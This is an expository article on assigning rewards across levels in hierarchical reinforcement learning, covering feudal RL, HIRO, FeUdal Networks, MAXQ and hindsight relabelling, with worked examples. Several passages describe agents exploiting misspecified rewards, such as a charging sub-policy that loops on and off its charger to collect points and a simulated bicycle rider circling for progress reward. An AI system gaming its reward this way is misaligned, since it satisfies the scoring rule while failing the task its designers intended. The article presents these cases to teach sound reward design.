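# Reward assignment across sub-goals in hierarchical reinforcement learning

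## Sub-goals, rewards and what it means for them to agree

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a program learns a long task by dividing it between levels. One level chooses sub-goals, which are intermediate results to aim for, and the level below learns how to reach them. Every level learns from a reward, a number that scores what it has just done. The task usually comes with a single reward for the whole job, so the designer needs a rule for rewarding each level. If the rule is poor, every level can do its own job well while the system as a whole does the task badly.

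### Reward, return and value

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single learner, called the agent, interacts with an environment. At each step, it observes the current state (everything about the situation that affects what can happen next), takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state.

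Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018) has a good small example, a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot distinguishes two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back to its base to recharge. A can earns 1, and a rescue after the battery runs flat costs 3. Recharging earns nothing. It can still be the right thing to do, because the agent maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards over time:

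$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a delay of ten steps reduces a can's worth to about a third.

Three other quantities come up often. The value function $v(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ under its present policy. The Q-value $q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and then follows the policy. The advantage is the difference, $A(s,a) = q(s,a) - v(s)$. If the robot can expect to collect four more cans on average when its battery is low, but five if it recharges at once, recharging has an advantage of one. The agent learns largely by estimating these quantities from experience and shifting its policy towards actions with a positive advantage.

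### Why split the task

*Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) points out that in many environments the only reward comes at the end of an episode. The learner then has little information about which of its actions mattered. A hierarchy reduces this problem by letting the learner choose between units larger than single actions, so there are fewer choices to assign reward to.

The most common formal version of such a unit is the option, a policy that runs for several steps. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), defines an option by three components: a rule for the states in which it may start, a policy that picks actions while it runs, and a function that gives the probability of stopping in each state. A higher-level policy picks an option and makes no further choice until that option stops. If the option runs for $\tau$ steps, the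 higher level treats them as one decision, whose reward is the discounted sum of the rewards from those steps. This can reduce hundreds of steps to a few higher-level decisions.

Feudal reinforcement learning uses another vocabulary, in which a manager sets sub-goals and a worker acts to reach them. Both are policies inside one program, often neural networks. The two vocabularies are compatible. The sub-goal is the result the manager picks, and the worker's behaviour on the way there is an option. In the two-level design that *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes, the sub-goal $g$ is a target state in condensed form, and the worker's reward at each step is minus the squared distance between $g$ and the condensed form of the state it has just reached. The worker therefore gets feedback at every step, even if the task itself gives a reward only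 once an hour.

Klissarov and colleagues describe three main benefits of hierarchy for learning. The agent explores better because it commits to coherent stretches of behaviour instead of changing course with each action. Credit for an outcome has to be passed back through fewer decisions, and skills learned in one task can be reused in another. They add that hierarchy also makes planning easier and can make an agent's behaviour easier for people to understand.

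Hierarchies also have drawbacks. A policy over single actions can always represent the best behaviour, so a hierarchy cannot improve the best achievable performance, and a fixed set of options can reduce it. The overview gives the example of a door-opening skill that saves the agent from learning the motor control but fails on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. Finding a good decomposition can also take more data and computation than solving the task without one. Klissarov and colleagues therefore consider a task's difficulty alone a weak reason to use a hierarchy. They expect hierarchies to help where tasks are long and the agent has many goals that share structure, as in web navigation, robotics and open-ended games such as Minecraft.

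It is still unclear what makes one decomposition better than another. Methods for finding options have such different objectives that they are hard to compare, and the overview leaves open whether any single method could work in general.

### One reward per part

Write $h$ for the full record of a run: the states, the actions, the sub-goals that the manager set and the rewards that the environment paid. In a system with $n$ parts, a reward-assignment scheme is a function

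$$f(h) = (r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n)$$

that turns this record into a separate stream of rewards for each part, whether the part is a level, a sub-goal or a sub-agent. The phrase comes from Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, who build a system with a manager, sub-managers and workers. They warn that badly specified rewards in the middle can set sub-managers competing against each other.

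All the parts are meant to serve one shared objective, $J$, which is the expected return on the whole task. Papers on hierarchy differ in how they relate the parts to $J$. *Skill-Latent Rewards* frames the problem as finding the upper and lower policies that together maximise one return. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) gives the two levels separate reward functions and lets each maximise its own. The second arrangement is easier to train, but whether it gives the same result as the first depends entirely on $f$.

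A scheme has to assign credit both across time and across parts. Credit across time is the older and better-studied problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as estimating an action's influence on an outcome from experience, and counts Q-values and advantages among the usual measures of that influence. The survey deliberately excludes the question of which of several agents deserves the credit. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems* (Agogino and Tumer, 2004) illustrates credit across time with the question of which of many moves won a checkers game, and credit across parts with the question of which player won a robot soccer game.

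In a hierarchy, it is hard to tell both when a failure happened and which level caused it. Suppose a delivery robot's manager sends it to the lift at step 10 and the parcel fails to arrive at step 300. The mistake could be anywhere in those 300 steps. It could also be at either level. The manager needs retraining if the lift was the wrong place to go, and the worker needs retraining if it was bad at getting there.

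The boundary between sharing credit in a team and sharing credit along a sequence depends partly on how the problem is written down. Agogino and Tumer show that one agent's problem over many steps can be rewritten as a one-step problem for many learners, where each state has its own learner that only picks the move out of that state. Ideas about either kind of credit sharing can therefore be applied to the other.

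In one example from Pignatelli and colleagues, the agent's first action alone determines whether it gets the reward. All later actions are therefore optimal, even though none of them contributes to the outcome. Any scheme that rewarded optimal behaviour would give full reward to a worker in charge of those later steps.

### Two tests of agreement

A scheme passes the same-optimum test if policies that are best for the assigned rewards are also best for the shared objective. The classic result of this kind concerns a single learner. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell showed that a designer can add reward without changing which policy is best by using a potential, which assigns a number to every state. The added reward is the change in that number as the agent moves from one state to the next. They also proved that any other kind of added reward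 can lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

A scheme passes the same-direction test if a change that raises one part's assigned reward, with the other parts fixed, never lowers the shared objective. Agogino and Tumer use the word "factored" for rewards with this property. Let $z$ and $z'$ be two joint behaviours of the system that differ only in what part $i$ does, and let $g_i$ be that part's reward. Their condition is that for every such pair

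$$g_i(z) \ge g_i(z') \iff J(z) \ge J(z').$$

The two-way arrow is slightly stricter than the wording of the test, because it also rules out a change that helps the whole but leaves the part's reward unchanged.

Neither test implies the other. Two robots carrying a table might get a team reward of 2 if both head for the left door, 1 if both head for the right door, and 0 if they disagree. If each robot receives the full team reward, the scheme trivially passes the same-direction test. But once both have settled on the right door, neither gains by switching alone. The scheme therefore fails the same-optimum test if "best" means best given what the other parts are doing, which is all a separate learner can find out by trial and error. Conversely, a scheme can pass the same-optimum test by ranking the best policy first, yet put all the others in the wrong order. A learner that reached the best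 policy would be fine, but learners often stop short, and along the way this one would sometimes receive more reward for making things worse.

Giving every part the shared objective $J$ as its reward automatically passes the same-direction test, but it makes the reward noisy. In a large system $J$ depends on every part, so a part's reward may well fall even when the part improves, because of something another part did. Agogino and Tumer measure this by what they call learnability, roughly how sensitive a part's reward is to its own actions compared with other parts' actions. Much of the work on reward assignment is a search for rewards that a part can learn from quickly and that still agree with $J$.

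### A robot that likes its charger too much

Agreement is easy to lose. Suppose a cleaning robot works a 110-minute shift. It starts on its charger with a full battery, which lasts for five rooms. Cleaning a room takes ten minutes, and so does a trip to the charger for a full recharge. The shared objective is the number of clean rooms, so the best shift is five rooms, one recharge and five more rooms. The control program has two parts, one that cleans and one that determines when to stop cleaning and go to the charger. Early in training, the robot keeps running out of battery in the corridor, so the designer gives the charging part 1 point each time the robot arrives at the charger.

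On the best shift, the charging part earns 1 point. But it can also roll the robot off the charger and straight back on, which takes two minutes. Fifty-five of these loops fill the shift and earn 55 points with no rooms cleaned, so the scheme fails the same-optimum test. It also fails the same-direction test. If the charging part adds five loops during the recharge on the best shift, and the cleaning part doesn't change, the charging part gains 5 points but one fewer room gets cleaned.

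Reducing the reward per visit would not change what the separate charging part does, because scaling down a part's only reward leaves its ranking of policies the same. At a tenth of a point per visit, looping is worth 5.5 to the charging part and the best shift only 0.1, so it would still loop. A single learner that collected both rewards would choose the best shift, which would be worth 10.1 to it, compared with 5.5 for looping.

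The potential-based method of Ng, Harada and Russell would give 1 point for arriving at the charger and take 1 away for leaving. Every loop then adds up to zero (ignoring discounting), so a single learner that also earns points for clean rooms no longer gains by circling. But a separate charging part that received only those points would have almost nothing to learn from, because arrivals and departures would cancel. The method's guarantee applies to extra reward added to the task's own, so it does not automatically cover parts that never receive the task's reward.

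Randløv and Alstrøm met a loop like this in practice in 1998. Their program was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with extra reward for progress towards it, and it learned to ride in circles. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives a more general warning that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them while losing the game. The chapter advises rewarding only the win. Hierarchical methods deliberately depart from that advice to speed up learning, so their designers have to show that the sub-rewards agree with the overall goal.

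### Five ways to set the rewards

Designers have not settled on how to reward the lower levels of a hierarchy. According to Klissarov and colleagues, some withhold the environment's reward from these levels, some combine it with a reward for the sub-goal, and some use it alone; no one has yet studied the trade-offs thoroughly. There are five main proposals.

- Pay for obedience: the worker earns its reward by reaching the sub-goal that the manager set, whether or not that helped the task.
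- Pay for where a sub-task ends: the designer attaches a pseudo-reward, used only in learning, to the states in which the sub-task can stop.
- Pay the upper level's advantage: the lower level receives a measure of how much better the upper level's choice turned out than its average.
- Split the objective and add up values: each sub-agent learns Q-values for its own share of the reward, and an arbitrator takes the action with the highest total.
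- Pay for the difference made: each part receives the shared objective minus what it would have been without that part's contribution.

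## Rewarding each level only for obeying the level above

In 1992, Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* introduced the idea of rewarding a worker only for obedience. It arranges Q-learners in a hierarchy modeled on a feudal fiefdom. Each manager sets tasks for the level below and controls that level's rewards and punishments, while its own reward depends on how well it carries out the orders from above. Only the bottom level acts in the environment. A command starts as an arbitrary symbol, and a worker learns its meaning by finding which actions earn reward while that command is in force.

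### Reward hiding and information hiding

Under Dayan and Hinton's first principle, reward hiding, a manager rewards a worker for achieving its sub-goal, whether or not this helps complete the manager's own task. A worker that misses its sub-goal gets no reward, even if its actions happen to complete the manager's task.

Reward hiding helps most early in training, when the manager's commands are close to random and the system almost never reaches the final goal. At that stage, a worker that depended on the task's own reward would have almost nothing to learn from. Under reward hiding, the worker can practice on any command, so the lower levels can become competent before the system has ever completed the task. The rule also determines which level loses reward for a failure. If the delivery robot's parcel never arrives, the worker loses reward only if it failed to reach the lift, and only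 the manager loses reward for choosing the lift.

The second principle, information hiding, limits what each level observes. A manager observes the state only at the level of detail of its own choices. It doesn't observe how the level below splits up its task, and the level below doesn't observe the order the manager received. The only information a manager needs from the level below is whether that level completed its task and at what cost. This keeps each learner's state space small.

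Dayan and Hinton acknowledged that a worker could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager if it knew the orders the manager had received. But if every level had that knowledge, each would face a state space as large as the whole problem. They worried more that, at a coarse grain, what happens next can depend on details the manager can't observe, which can make the manager's problem insoluble.

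### Learning only from obeyed commands

The test is a maze with a goal in an unknown place. The program divides the maze into quarters, keeps dividing each quarter the same way down to single squares, and assigns a manager to every area at every level. Most managers can give five commands: go north, south, east or west, or search for the goal inside the current area. The top manager can only order a search, since there is nowhere else to go, and the bottom level can only move.

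Each manager keeps a Q-value for every command, which estimates the length of the path after that command. The value depends on the agent's position at the next finer grain and on the command the manager has received from the level above. At each step, the levels choose commands from the top down, with some randomness, and the agent makes the move that the lowest level picks. If that move takes the agent into a new area at some level, the manager at that level updates its Q-value only if every level below obeyed the command it was given.

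Without this restriction, if a manager orders the agent east and the agent mistakenly goes north and reaches the goal, an ordinary update would credit the command "east" with the result of going north. Managers should learn, as Dayan and Hinton put it, only from "the fruits of the honest labour of sub-managers". However, upper levels learn little until the lower ones obey. In the experiment, learning at first proceeded from the bottom up. Later the top levels also found good commands and began to guide the levels below, which sped up learning because the top levels have far fewer states to learn about.

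Dayan and Hinton compared the feudal system with ordinary Q-learning on a maze of 32 by 32 squares, measuring the average number of steps to the goal. The feudal system was slower at first because it made many moves that carried out no command, and it had to learn not to issue impossible commands or order searches in the wrong area. After that it learned much faster than Q-learning, because a single high-level command could send the agent to a distant part of the maze. When they moved the goal, the feudal system was again slower at first because it kept searching the old location, but it then learned faster because it could still navigate the maze. Tests on mazes of other sizes suggested that the feudal system overtakes Q-learning sooner in more complex mazes.

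Dayan and Hinton put little effort into tuning the learning parameters and advised care in interpreting the results, so the size of the advantage means little. Most of the moves the system learned were correct, except on one side of a barrier, but in one square it went north when south was better. They traced such errors to how they had divided the space.

### Paying for closeness

In a grid maze, a worker either carries out its command or doesn't, but a robot with continuous joint positions will almost never reach a target state exactly, so modern versions reward the worker for getting close. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats this goal-setting arrangement as one of the major forms of hierarchy.

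A common point of comparison for later work is HIRO, which Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Every $c$ steps, HIRO's manager outputs a goal $g_t$, which is a desired change in the robot's position and posture. The worker's reward for each step is minus the distance still to go:

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert_2$$

If the goal is "two metres east" and the robot moves half a metre east, the worker's reward is $-1.5$. Before the next step, the program reduces the goal to one and a half metres east, so the target stays at the same spot on the floor. The manager receives the task's reward, summed over the $c$ steps, and the worker receives none of it.

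HIRO therefore keeps reward hiding but, unlike the 1992 rule, gives credit for near misses. Dayan and Hinton mention a system by Jameson, also from 1992, that already did this. Its low-level learner received a reward that depended on its squared distance from a commanded path, and the system learned to balance a pole.

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". The best policies it found within ten million steps reached the end of a maze in 99% of trials. They succeeded in 92% of trials on a task that requires pushing a block out of the way, and in 66% on one that requires pushing a block into a chasm and walking across it. A single policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress. The team also tried the option-critic, an earlier method whose sub-policies learn only from the task's reward, but no version of it performed reasonably well. They suspect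 that the task's reward gives too little guidance for learning to walk, which is the same argument Dayan and Hinton made.

The reward depends heavily on how the system measures distance. HIRO uses raw positions, so the worker's reward is informative from the first step. Measuring distance in a representation learned during training instead reduced success in the maze from 99% to zero.

### Letting some of the task's reward through

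Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, had already relaxed reward hiding. In their system, usually shortened to FuN, a goal is a direction in a learned state space. The worker's obedience reward measures how well its recent movement lines up with the directions it received over the last $c$ steps:

$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\left(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\right)$$

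The cosine is 1 for movement in the ordered direction and $-1$ for movement in the opposite direction. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can cause a shift in some direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary new place.

The worker then maximises a weighted sum $R_t + \alpha R^I_t$, where $R_t$ is the task return, $R^I_t$ is the return from obedience, and $\alpha$ is the weight on obedience. A worker can now get a higher total by ignoring an order when doing so helps the task, which reward hiding was meant to prevent.

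The manager still learns only from the task's reward, but by a different rule from the 1992 one. If an episode turned out better than expected, FuN shifts the manager's goal towards the direction in which the worker actually moved. The manager can therefore learn something even when the worker disobeys. The manager's advantage scales this shift and trains only the manager; giving it to the worker as a reward is a separate scheme.

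On a set of Atari games, a purely feudal version, in which the worker received only the obedience reward, did worse than the full system. It still beat the other altered versions, including one with no obedience reward, in which the manager's output was just another internal signal. Both kinds of reward seem to help, and the best mixture depends on the game. Scores in Gravitar and Amidar rose as $\alpha$, the weight on the obedience reward, increased from 0 to 1, but in other games the best value could be lower.

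FuN's clearest success was in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards. FuN cleared the first room in fewer than 200 million training steps and later scored up to 2,600 points. A standard recurrent network needed more than 300 million steps to clear that room and then stayed at 400 points until about 900 million steps. In Seaquest and Breakout, which seem to need less foresight, the standard network did better.

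Nachum and colleagues later reported that FuN learned almost nothing on their ant tasks. However, they had no official code and rebuilt FuN's main features inside HIRO, so the result is better evidence about those features on that robot than about the original system.

### Sub-goals that are out of reach or useless

A worker rewarded only for obeying its manager depends on the manager to set sensible sub-goals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists impossible sub-goals as a practical difficulty of the whole approach. Attempts to fix other problems can also cause them. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes managers that learn to place sub-goals in safe areas the worker can't reach, such as a spot behind an obstacle.

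Useless sub-goals also waste effort. Dayan and Hinton noted that each worker in their system must learn every task its manager can set, including useless ones. They therefore expected the system to suit environments where the assigned tasks can change, since a skill that is useless today may help later.

In *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues explain why managers are slow to correct bad orders. Early in training, the worker fails at almost everything. When a goal leads to a poor return, the manager can't tell whether the goal was bad or the worker was too unskilled to reach it. Their repair gives the manager a stake in the worker's success. If $\eta_m$ is the manager's expected return from the task and $\eta_w$ is the worker's expected return from obedience, the manager now maximises

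$$\eta_m' = \eta_m + \lambda\, \eta_w$$

and the learning signal from the worker's reward passes back through the goal to the manager. The weights they used were small, between 0.005 and 0.02. On a task where the ant gathers apples and avoids bombs, the average return rose from 3.04 to 4.10. On a simulated highway, where the program controls some of the cars to smooth out traffic jams, it rose from 3,852 to 4,546.

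Large weights slowed or stopped learning, because the manager can most reliably raise the worker's success by asking for very little. If it orders the ant to stay where it is, the worker obeys perfectly but collects no apples. The extra term makes the learning signal clearer but aligns the manager less closely with the shared objective.

Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies*, measure how reachable a sub-goal is by dividing the worker's distance from it at the end of the sub-task by the distance at the start. A lower ratio, $\mathcal{R}$, is better. A worker that starts 10 metres away and finishes 3 metres away scores 0.3, which is better than the 0.4 scored by one that starts at 5 and finishes at 2, even though the second ends up closer.

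They then bound the return that a learned manager and worker lose compared with the best pair:

$$V^{*} - V \;\le\; \frac{2r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(I + 2\mathcal{R}_{\max} + 4\gamma^k\right)$$

$I$ stands for policy inconsistency. It grows with the largest gap between the best and learned workers' action probabilities, and with the ratio between the probabilities that the best and learned managers give to a sub-goal. If the learned worker matches the best one, $I$ is zero. The other two terms in the brackets penalize poor reachability, where $\mathcal{R}_{\max}$ is the worst ratio in any sub-task and $k$ is the number of steps in a sub-task. The factor in front contains $r_{\max}$, the largest reward for one step.

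The bound is too loose to guarantee much. With a discount factor of 0.99, sub-tasks of ten steps and a maximum reward of 1, the formula allows a loss of about 72,000 even if $I$ and $\mathcal{R}_{\max}$ are both zero, although no policy can earn a return above 100. The bound is still useful because it shows that reachability is a separate source of loss. The manager can reduce this loss by setting nearer goals, and the worker can reduce it by getting better at reaching them.

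Luo and colleagues built a method on this, adding $\mathcal{R}$ as a penalty to both levels. It beat both HIRO and the method of Kreidieh and colleagues on various maze and robot-arm tasks. Removing the manager's penalty hurt performance more than removing the worker's, which suggests that the choice of sub-goals was the larger part of the problem. Penalizing the manager too heavily made it explore less, much as a large $\lambda$ can make it settle for easy goals.

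*Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a stricter repair that moves back towards the 1992 rule. The manager receives credit for a sub-goal only if the worker reaches it. After a miss, the program records a return of zero for that sub-goal and treats the episode as over, so the manager also loses all later reward. If the worker got partway, the program adds a second record that gives credit for the last waypoint it reached. Dayan and Hinton's managers made no update after a disobeyed command, whereas here each failure counts against the sub-goal. The manager can become too cautious, because it learns to avoid any region where the worker has failed. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a separate exploration policy that sends the agent to rarely visited places.

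### Old experience from a worker that has changed

Many learners store past experience and train on it repeatedly, so they need much less interaction with the environment. In a hierarchy, the manager's records go out of date as the worker learns. An early record may show that the robot fell over when the manager ordered it to move "two metres east". After another month of training, the worker could carry out the same order, but training on the old record would still lower the manager's estimate of the order's value.

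HIRO's answer is to rewrite the order in the record. The states and the worker's actions stay as they were, and the program looks for the goal $\tilde g$ that would make today's worker act most nearly as the old one did. With $\mu$ as the present worker's policy, that is the goal that minimises

$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde g_i) \rVert_2^2$$

HIRO tries only ten candidate goals: the original goal, the movement that actually took place, and eight random variations on that movement. In Nachum and colleagues' tests, training without any correction still did quite well on the easier tasks, but the correction clearly helped on the two tasks with movable blocks. On apple gathering, HIRO did worse than a version that trained the worker first and then froze it, which the team took as a sign that the correction was imperfect.

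The hierarchical actor-critic method in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) rewrites the record differently, training each manager as if the worker below it were already perfect. If the manager orders state A and the robot ends up in state B, the program stores the episode as though the manager had ordered B. A perfect worker would have reached B on request, so the record stays valid however much the real worker changes.

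With this choice, the manager's reward can depend only on where the robot ended up, because nobody knows what route a perfect worker would have taken. Levy and colleagues give the manager $-1$ for each sub-goal that doesn't complete the task and 0 for one that does, so the manager learns to finish in few sub-goals. This reward suits tasks where the aim is to reach a target quickly, but it doesn't account for anything good or bad that happens on the way.

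Rewriting also leaves only successful orders in memory, so the manager would learn nothing about sub-goals too distant to reach and might start choosing them. The method therefore tests a random fraction of the sub-goals. During a test, the worker follows its current policy without exploratory noise, and if it fails to reach the sub-goal within its limit of $H$ actions, the manager receives a reward of $-H$. A sub-goal that even a perfect worker couldn't reach in time receives only penalties. One that the current worker can't reach yet receives some penalties but far more rewritten records with favourable rewards, so it keeps most of its value.

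In Levy and colleagues' experiments, three levels beat two and two beat one on every task, and the two-level version beat HIRO on all three tasks where both were tested. But Kreidieh and colleagues could not get hierarchical actor-critic to solve a task in which a two-legged robot dribbles a football, while HIRO learned it slowly. Hwang and colleagues also object that hindsight rewriting at the manager's level leads the manager to choose ineffective sub-goals repeatedly. That criticism applies most directly to rewriting without penalties for missed sub-goals, a gap that Levy and colleagues' tests address.

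In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021) proved that rewriting gives the manager stable data if a sub-goal specifies the entire state. The penalty tests bring back some instability, because they depend on the current worker. A larger problem arises when objects move on their own and the sub-goal covers only the robot. In tennis, a manager might find a series of racket positions that meets the ball. If the worker then learns to reach each position sooner, the racket arrives before the ball and the old plan fails, even though the worker has become better at obeying. Gürtler and colleagues therefore add a time to each sub-goal and reward the worker only if it is at the sub-goal at that moment.

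### Whether obedience serves the shared objective

Rewarding the worker only for obedience can fail the same-direction test. Suppose the delivery robot always ends up at either the lift or the stairs. The lift keeps breaking down, so only 10% of parcels arrive when the robot goes there, compared with 40% when it goes to the stairs. If the manager orders the lift, a worker that obeys half the time delivers 25% of parcels, and training it to obey 90% of the time cuts deliveries to 13%. If the manager orders the stairs, the same training raises deliveries from 25% to 37%.

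The manager in HIRO receives the task's own reward, so a change that raises its return also raises the shared objective. With enough experience, it should learn to choose the stairs as the worker's goal, and then the worker's obedience helps. Whether the worker's reward agrees with the shared objective therefore depends entirely on which goals the manager chooses.

Whether the hierarchy passes the same-optimum test also depends on how finely the manager can direct the worker. In the apple-gathering task, a worker rewarded only for getting close to its goal has no reason to walk around a bomb in its way. The manager can steer the worker around the bomb by placing a sub-goal off to one side, but only if the manager sets sub-goals often enough. A manager that set a new sub-goal at every step could dictate the whole route, but the hierarchy would no longer reduce the number of decisions.

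Proofs that these systems converge don't guarantee the best overall behavior. Carvalho, Melo and Santos, in *Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), showed that if the worker's policy converges to the best one for its own reward, a manager using Q-learning converges to the best choice of goals for that worker. A summary on AIhub (2024), *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning*, calls this the correct solution at all levels, but it is correct for each level's own reward, and the theorem allows almost any reward for the worker, including a badly chosen one. Manenti and Iannelli, in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also leave the worker's reward to the designer. Their two levels converge to an equilibrium in which neither gains by changing alone, but an equilibrium can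 be worse than an available alternative, as it was when the two robots settled on the worse door.

Rewarding obedience offers some protection against that trap. In Carvalho and colleagues' set-up, the worker's best way of reaching a given goal doesn't depend on which goals the manager prefers, so a worker that has practised every goal will be ready when the manager tries a better one. Under a shared team reward, by contrast, a robot that has only carried the table to the right-hand door gains nothing by learning the way to the left-hand door.

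## Rewarding sub-tasks for the state in which they end

A worker that earns reward only for getting close to its goal is not penalized for hitting a bomb on the way. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2000) gave each sub-task the environment's reward for the steps it takes, so penalties along the route lower its total reward. The designer then adds a pseudo-reward that depends on the state in which the sub-task ends.

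In Dietterich's method, MAXQ, the designer writes the hierarchy by hand, much as a programmer divides a program into subroutines. Each sub-task has a termination condition, which separates the states where it can run from the states where it stops. It also has a list of permitted actions, which can be basic actions or other sub-tasks. Finally, it has a pseudo-reward, which designers typically set to 0 for the end states they want and to a negative number for the rest.

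### Adding up the value of a taxi ride

Dietterich illustrates the method with a taxi on a five-by-five grid. A passenger waits at one of four marked squares and wants to go to one of those four. The reward is −1 for every action, 20 for a delivery, and −10 for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place. The whole task, Root, calls two sub-tasks, Get and Put. Get calls Navigate, which drives the taxi to a marked square, and then picks up the passenger. Put calls Navigate with a different target and then puts the passenger down.

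Let $V(i,s)$ be the return that sub-task $i$ can expect from state $s$ until it ends. If $i$ starts by calling $a$, which may be a basic action or another sub-task, its Q-value splits in two:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

The first term is the return while $a$ runs. The second, the completion function, is the return from when $a$ ends until $i$ ends. The program can split $V(a,s)$ in the same way, and so on down to a basic action, whose value is its expected immediate reward.

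Suppose the taxi is one square south of the passenger, and the destination is seven moves from there. The ride takes one move, a pickup, seven more moves and a putdown. That costs 10 and earns 20, so the value of the starting state is 10. MAXQ reaches the same number from four stored terms:

- $-1$ for the move north;
- $0$ for completing Navigate, because the taxi has arrived;
- $-1$ for completing Get, which still needs the pickup;
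- $12$ for completing Root, which is 20 for the delivery minus 8 for the actions in Put.

The sum is $-1 + 0 - 1 + 12 = 10$. Dietterich proved that the value of any policy the hierarchy allows can be split this way. Pseudo-rewards are not part of the sum because they affect only which policies the sub-tasks learn.

The split saves work because each sub-task can ignore most of the situation. The full task has 500 states. Navigate depends only on the taxi's square and its target, which makes 100 combinations, and Get can ignore the destination. However, the 12 in the sum belongs to Root, so Get's own reward doesn't reflect how its end state affects the rest of the ride unless the designer puts that information into the pseudo-reward.

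### Best for each part or best for the whole

A policy is hierarchically optimal if it has the highest return of all the policies that the hierarchy allows. It is recursively optimal if each sub-task's policy is optimal for the environment's reward plus that sub-task's pseudo-reward, given the policies of the sub-tasks it calls.

Dietterich illustrates the difference with a shopping example. In a sub-task for buying milk, the shopper goes to the nearest shop. If the shopper also needs film and a more distant shop sells both, the best overall plan is to buy both there, even though the longer trip would be wasteful for milk alone.

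Other methods of the time reached hierarchical optimality. Parr had proved it for a method in which the programmer writes a partial policy for each sub-task, and Sutton, Precup and Singh had proved it for a fixed set of options. Dietterich could have adapted Parr's algorithm to MAXQ but chose the weaker standard of recursive optimality, which lets the program solve a sub-task without knowing the context in which another task will call it. Navigate can then serve both Get and Put. If the best way to navigate depended on what the taxi would do next, the program would need a separate version for each use, and Navigate could no longer ignore the passenger.

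MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy with probability 1. The proof needs a fixed rule for breaking ties, because two policies can be equally good for a sub-task but end it in different states, from which the level above has to continue.

### Two doors

In Dietterich's main example of the difference between the two standards, a robot starts in a left-hand room and must reach a goal in the right-hand one. Two doors connect the rooms, and every move gives a reward of -1. A sub-task called Exit ends when the robot goes through either door, and another sub-task then takes it to the goal. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one.

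If the designer sets both pseudo-rewards to 0, Exit learns to take the nearer door. If the robot stands two moves from the lower door and four from the upper one, it leaves by the lower door and needs eight moves in all, although the route through the upper door takes six. The policy is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal, so the scheme fails the same-optimum test. It also fails the same-direction test, because switching from the upper door to the lower one raises Exit's reward from $-4$ to $-2$ but lowers the return on the whole task from $-6$ to $-8$.

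Now suppose the designer sets the pseudo-rewards to $-2$ for the upper door and $-6$ for the lower one, which are the true values of those two states. From the same square, Exit earns $-4 - 2 = -6$ through the upper door and $-2 - 6 = -8$ through the lower one. These are the returns on the whole task, so the best policy for Exit is now also best for the whole task. Pseudo-rewards of 0 and $-4$ would work equally well, because the robot has to leave by one of the doors and only the difference between their pseudo-rewards matters.

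This is difficult because the true values are part of what the system is trying to learn, and they depend on the robot's policy in the other room. Dean and Lin (1995) proposed starting with guesses, solving every sub-task, recomputing the values of the doors and repeating. They proved that this leads to a hierarchically optimal policy, but each round requires solving the hierarchy again, which can take longer than solving the task without a hierarchy. Parr instead proposed computing policies for a set of different pseudo-rewards. This method comes as close to hierarchical optimality as the designer likes, but it requires a lot of computation.

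Dietterich concluded that in practice the designer has to choose the pseudo-rewards. In his experiments he used 0 for the desired end states and a fixed penalty, such as $-100$, for all others, which worked very well on the problems he tried. A designer who is unsure which of a few settings to use can define several copies of a sub-task with different pseudo-rewards and let the learning algorithm pick the best.

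### Endless loops and unlimited losses

Dietterich found it easy to make mistakes in these definitions. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the designer counts the second sub-task as successful when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the right-hand room, which looks natural because it mirrors the definition of Exit. From most squares in the right-hand room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the left-hand room. Exit then sends it through a door again, and the robot goes back and forth forever, even though both sub-tasks succeed every time by their own definitions. Counting only the goal as success fixes this case, but Dietterich warns that such bugs can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

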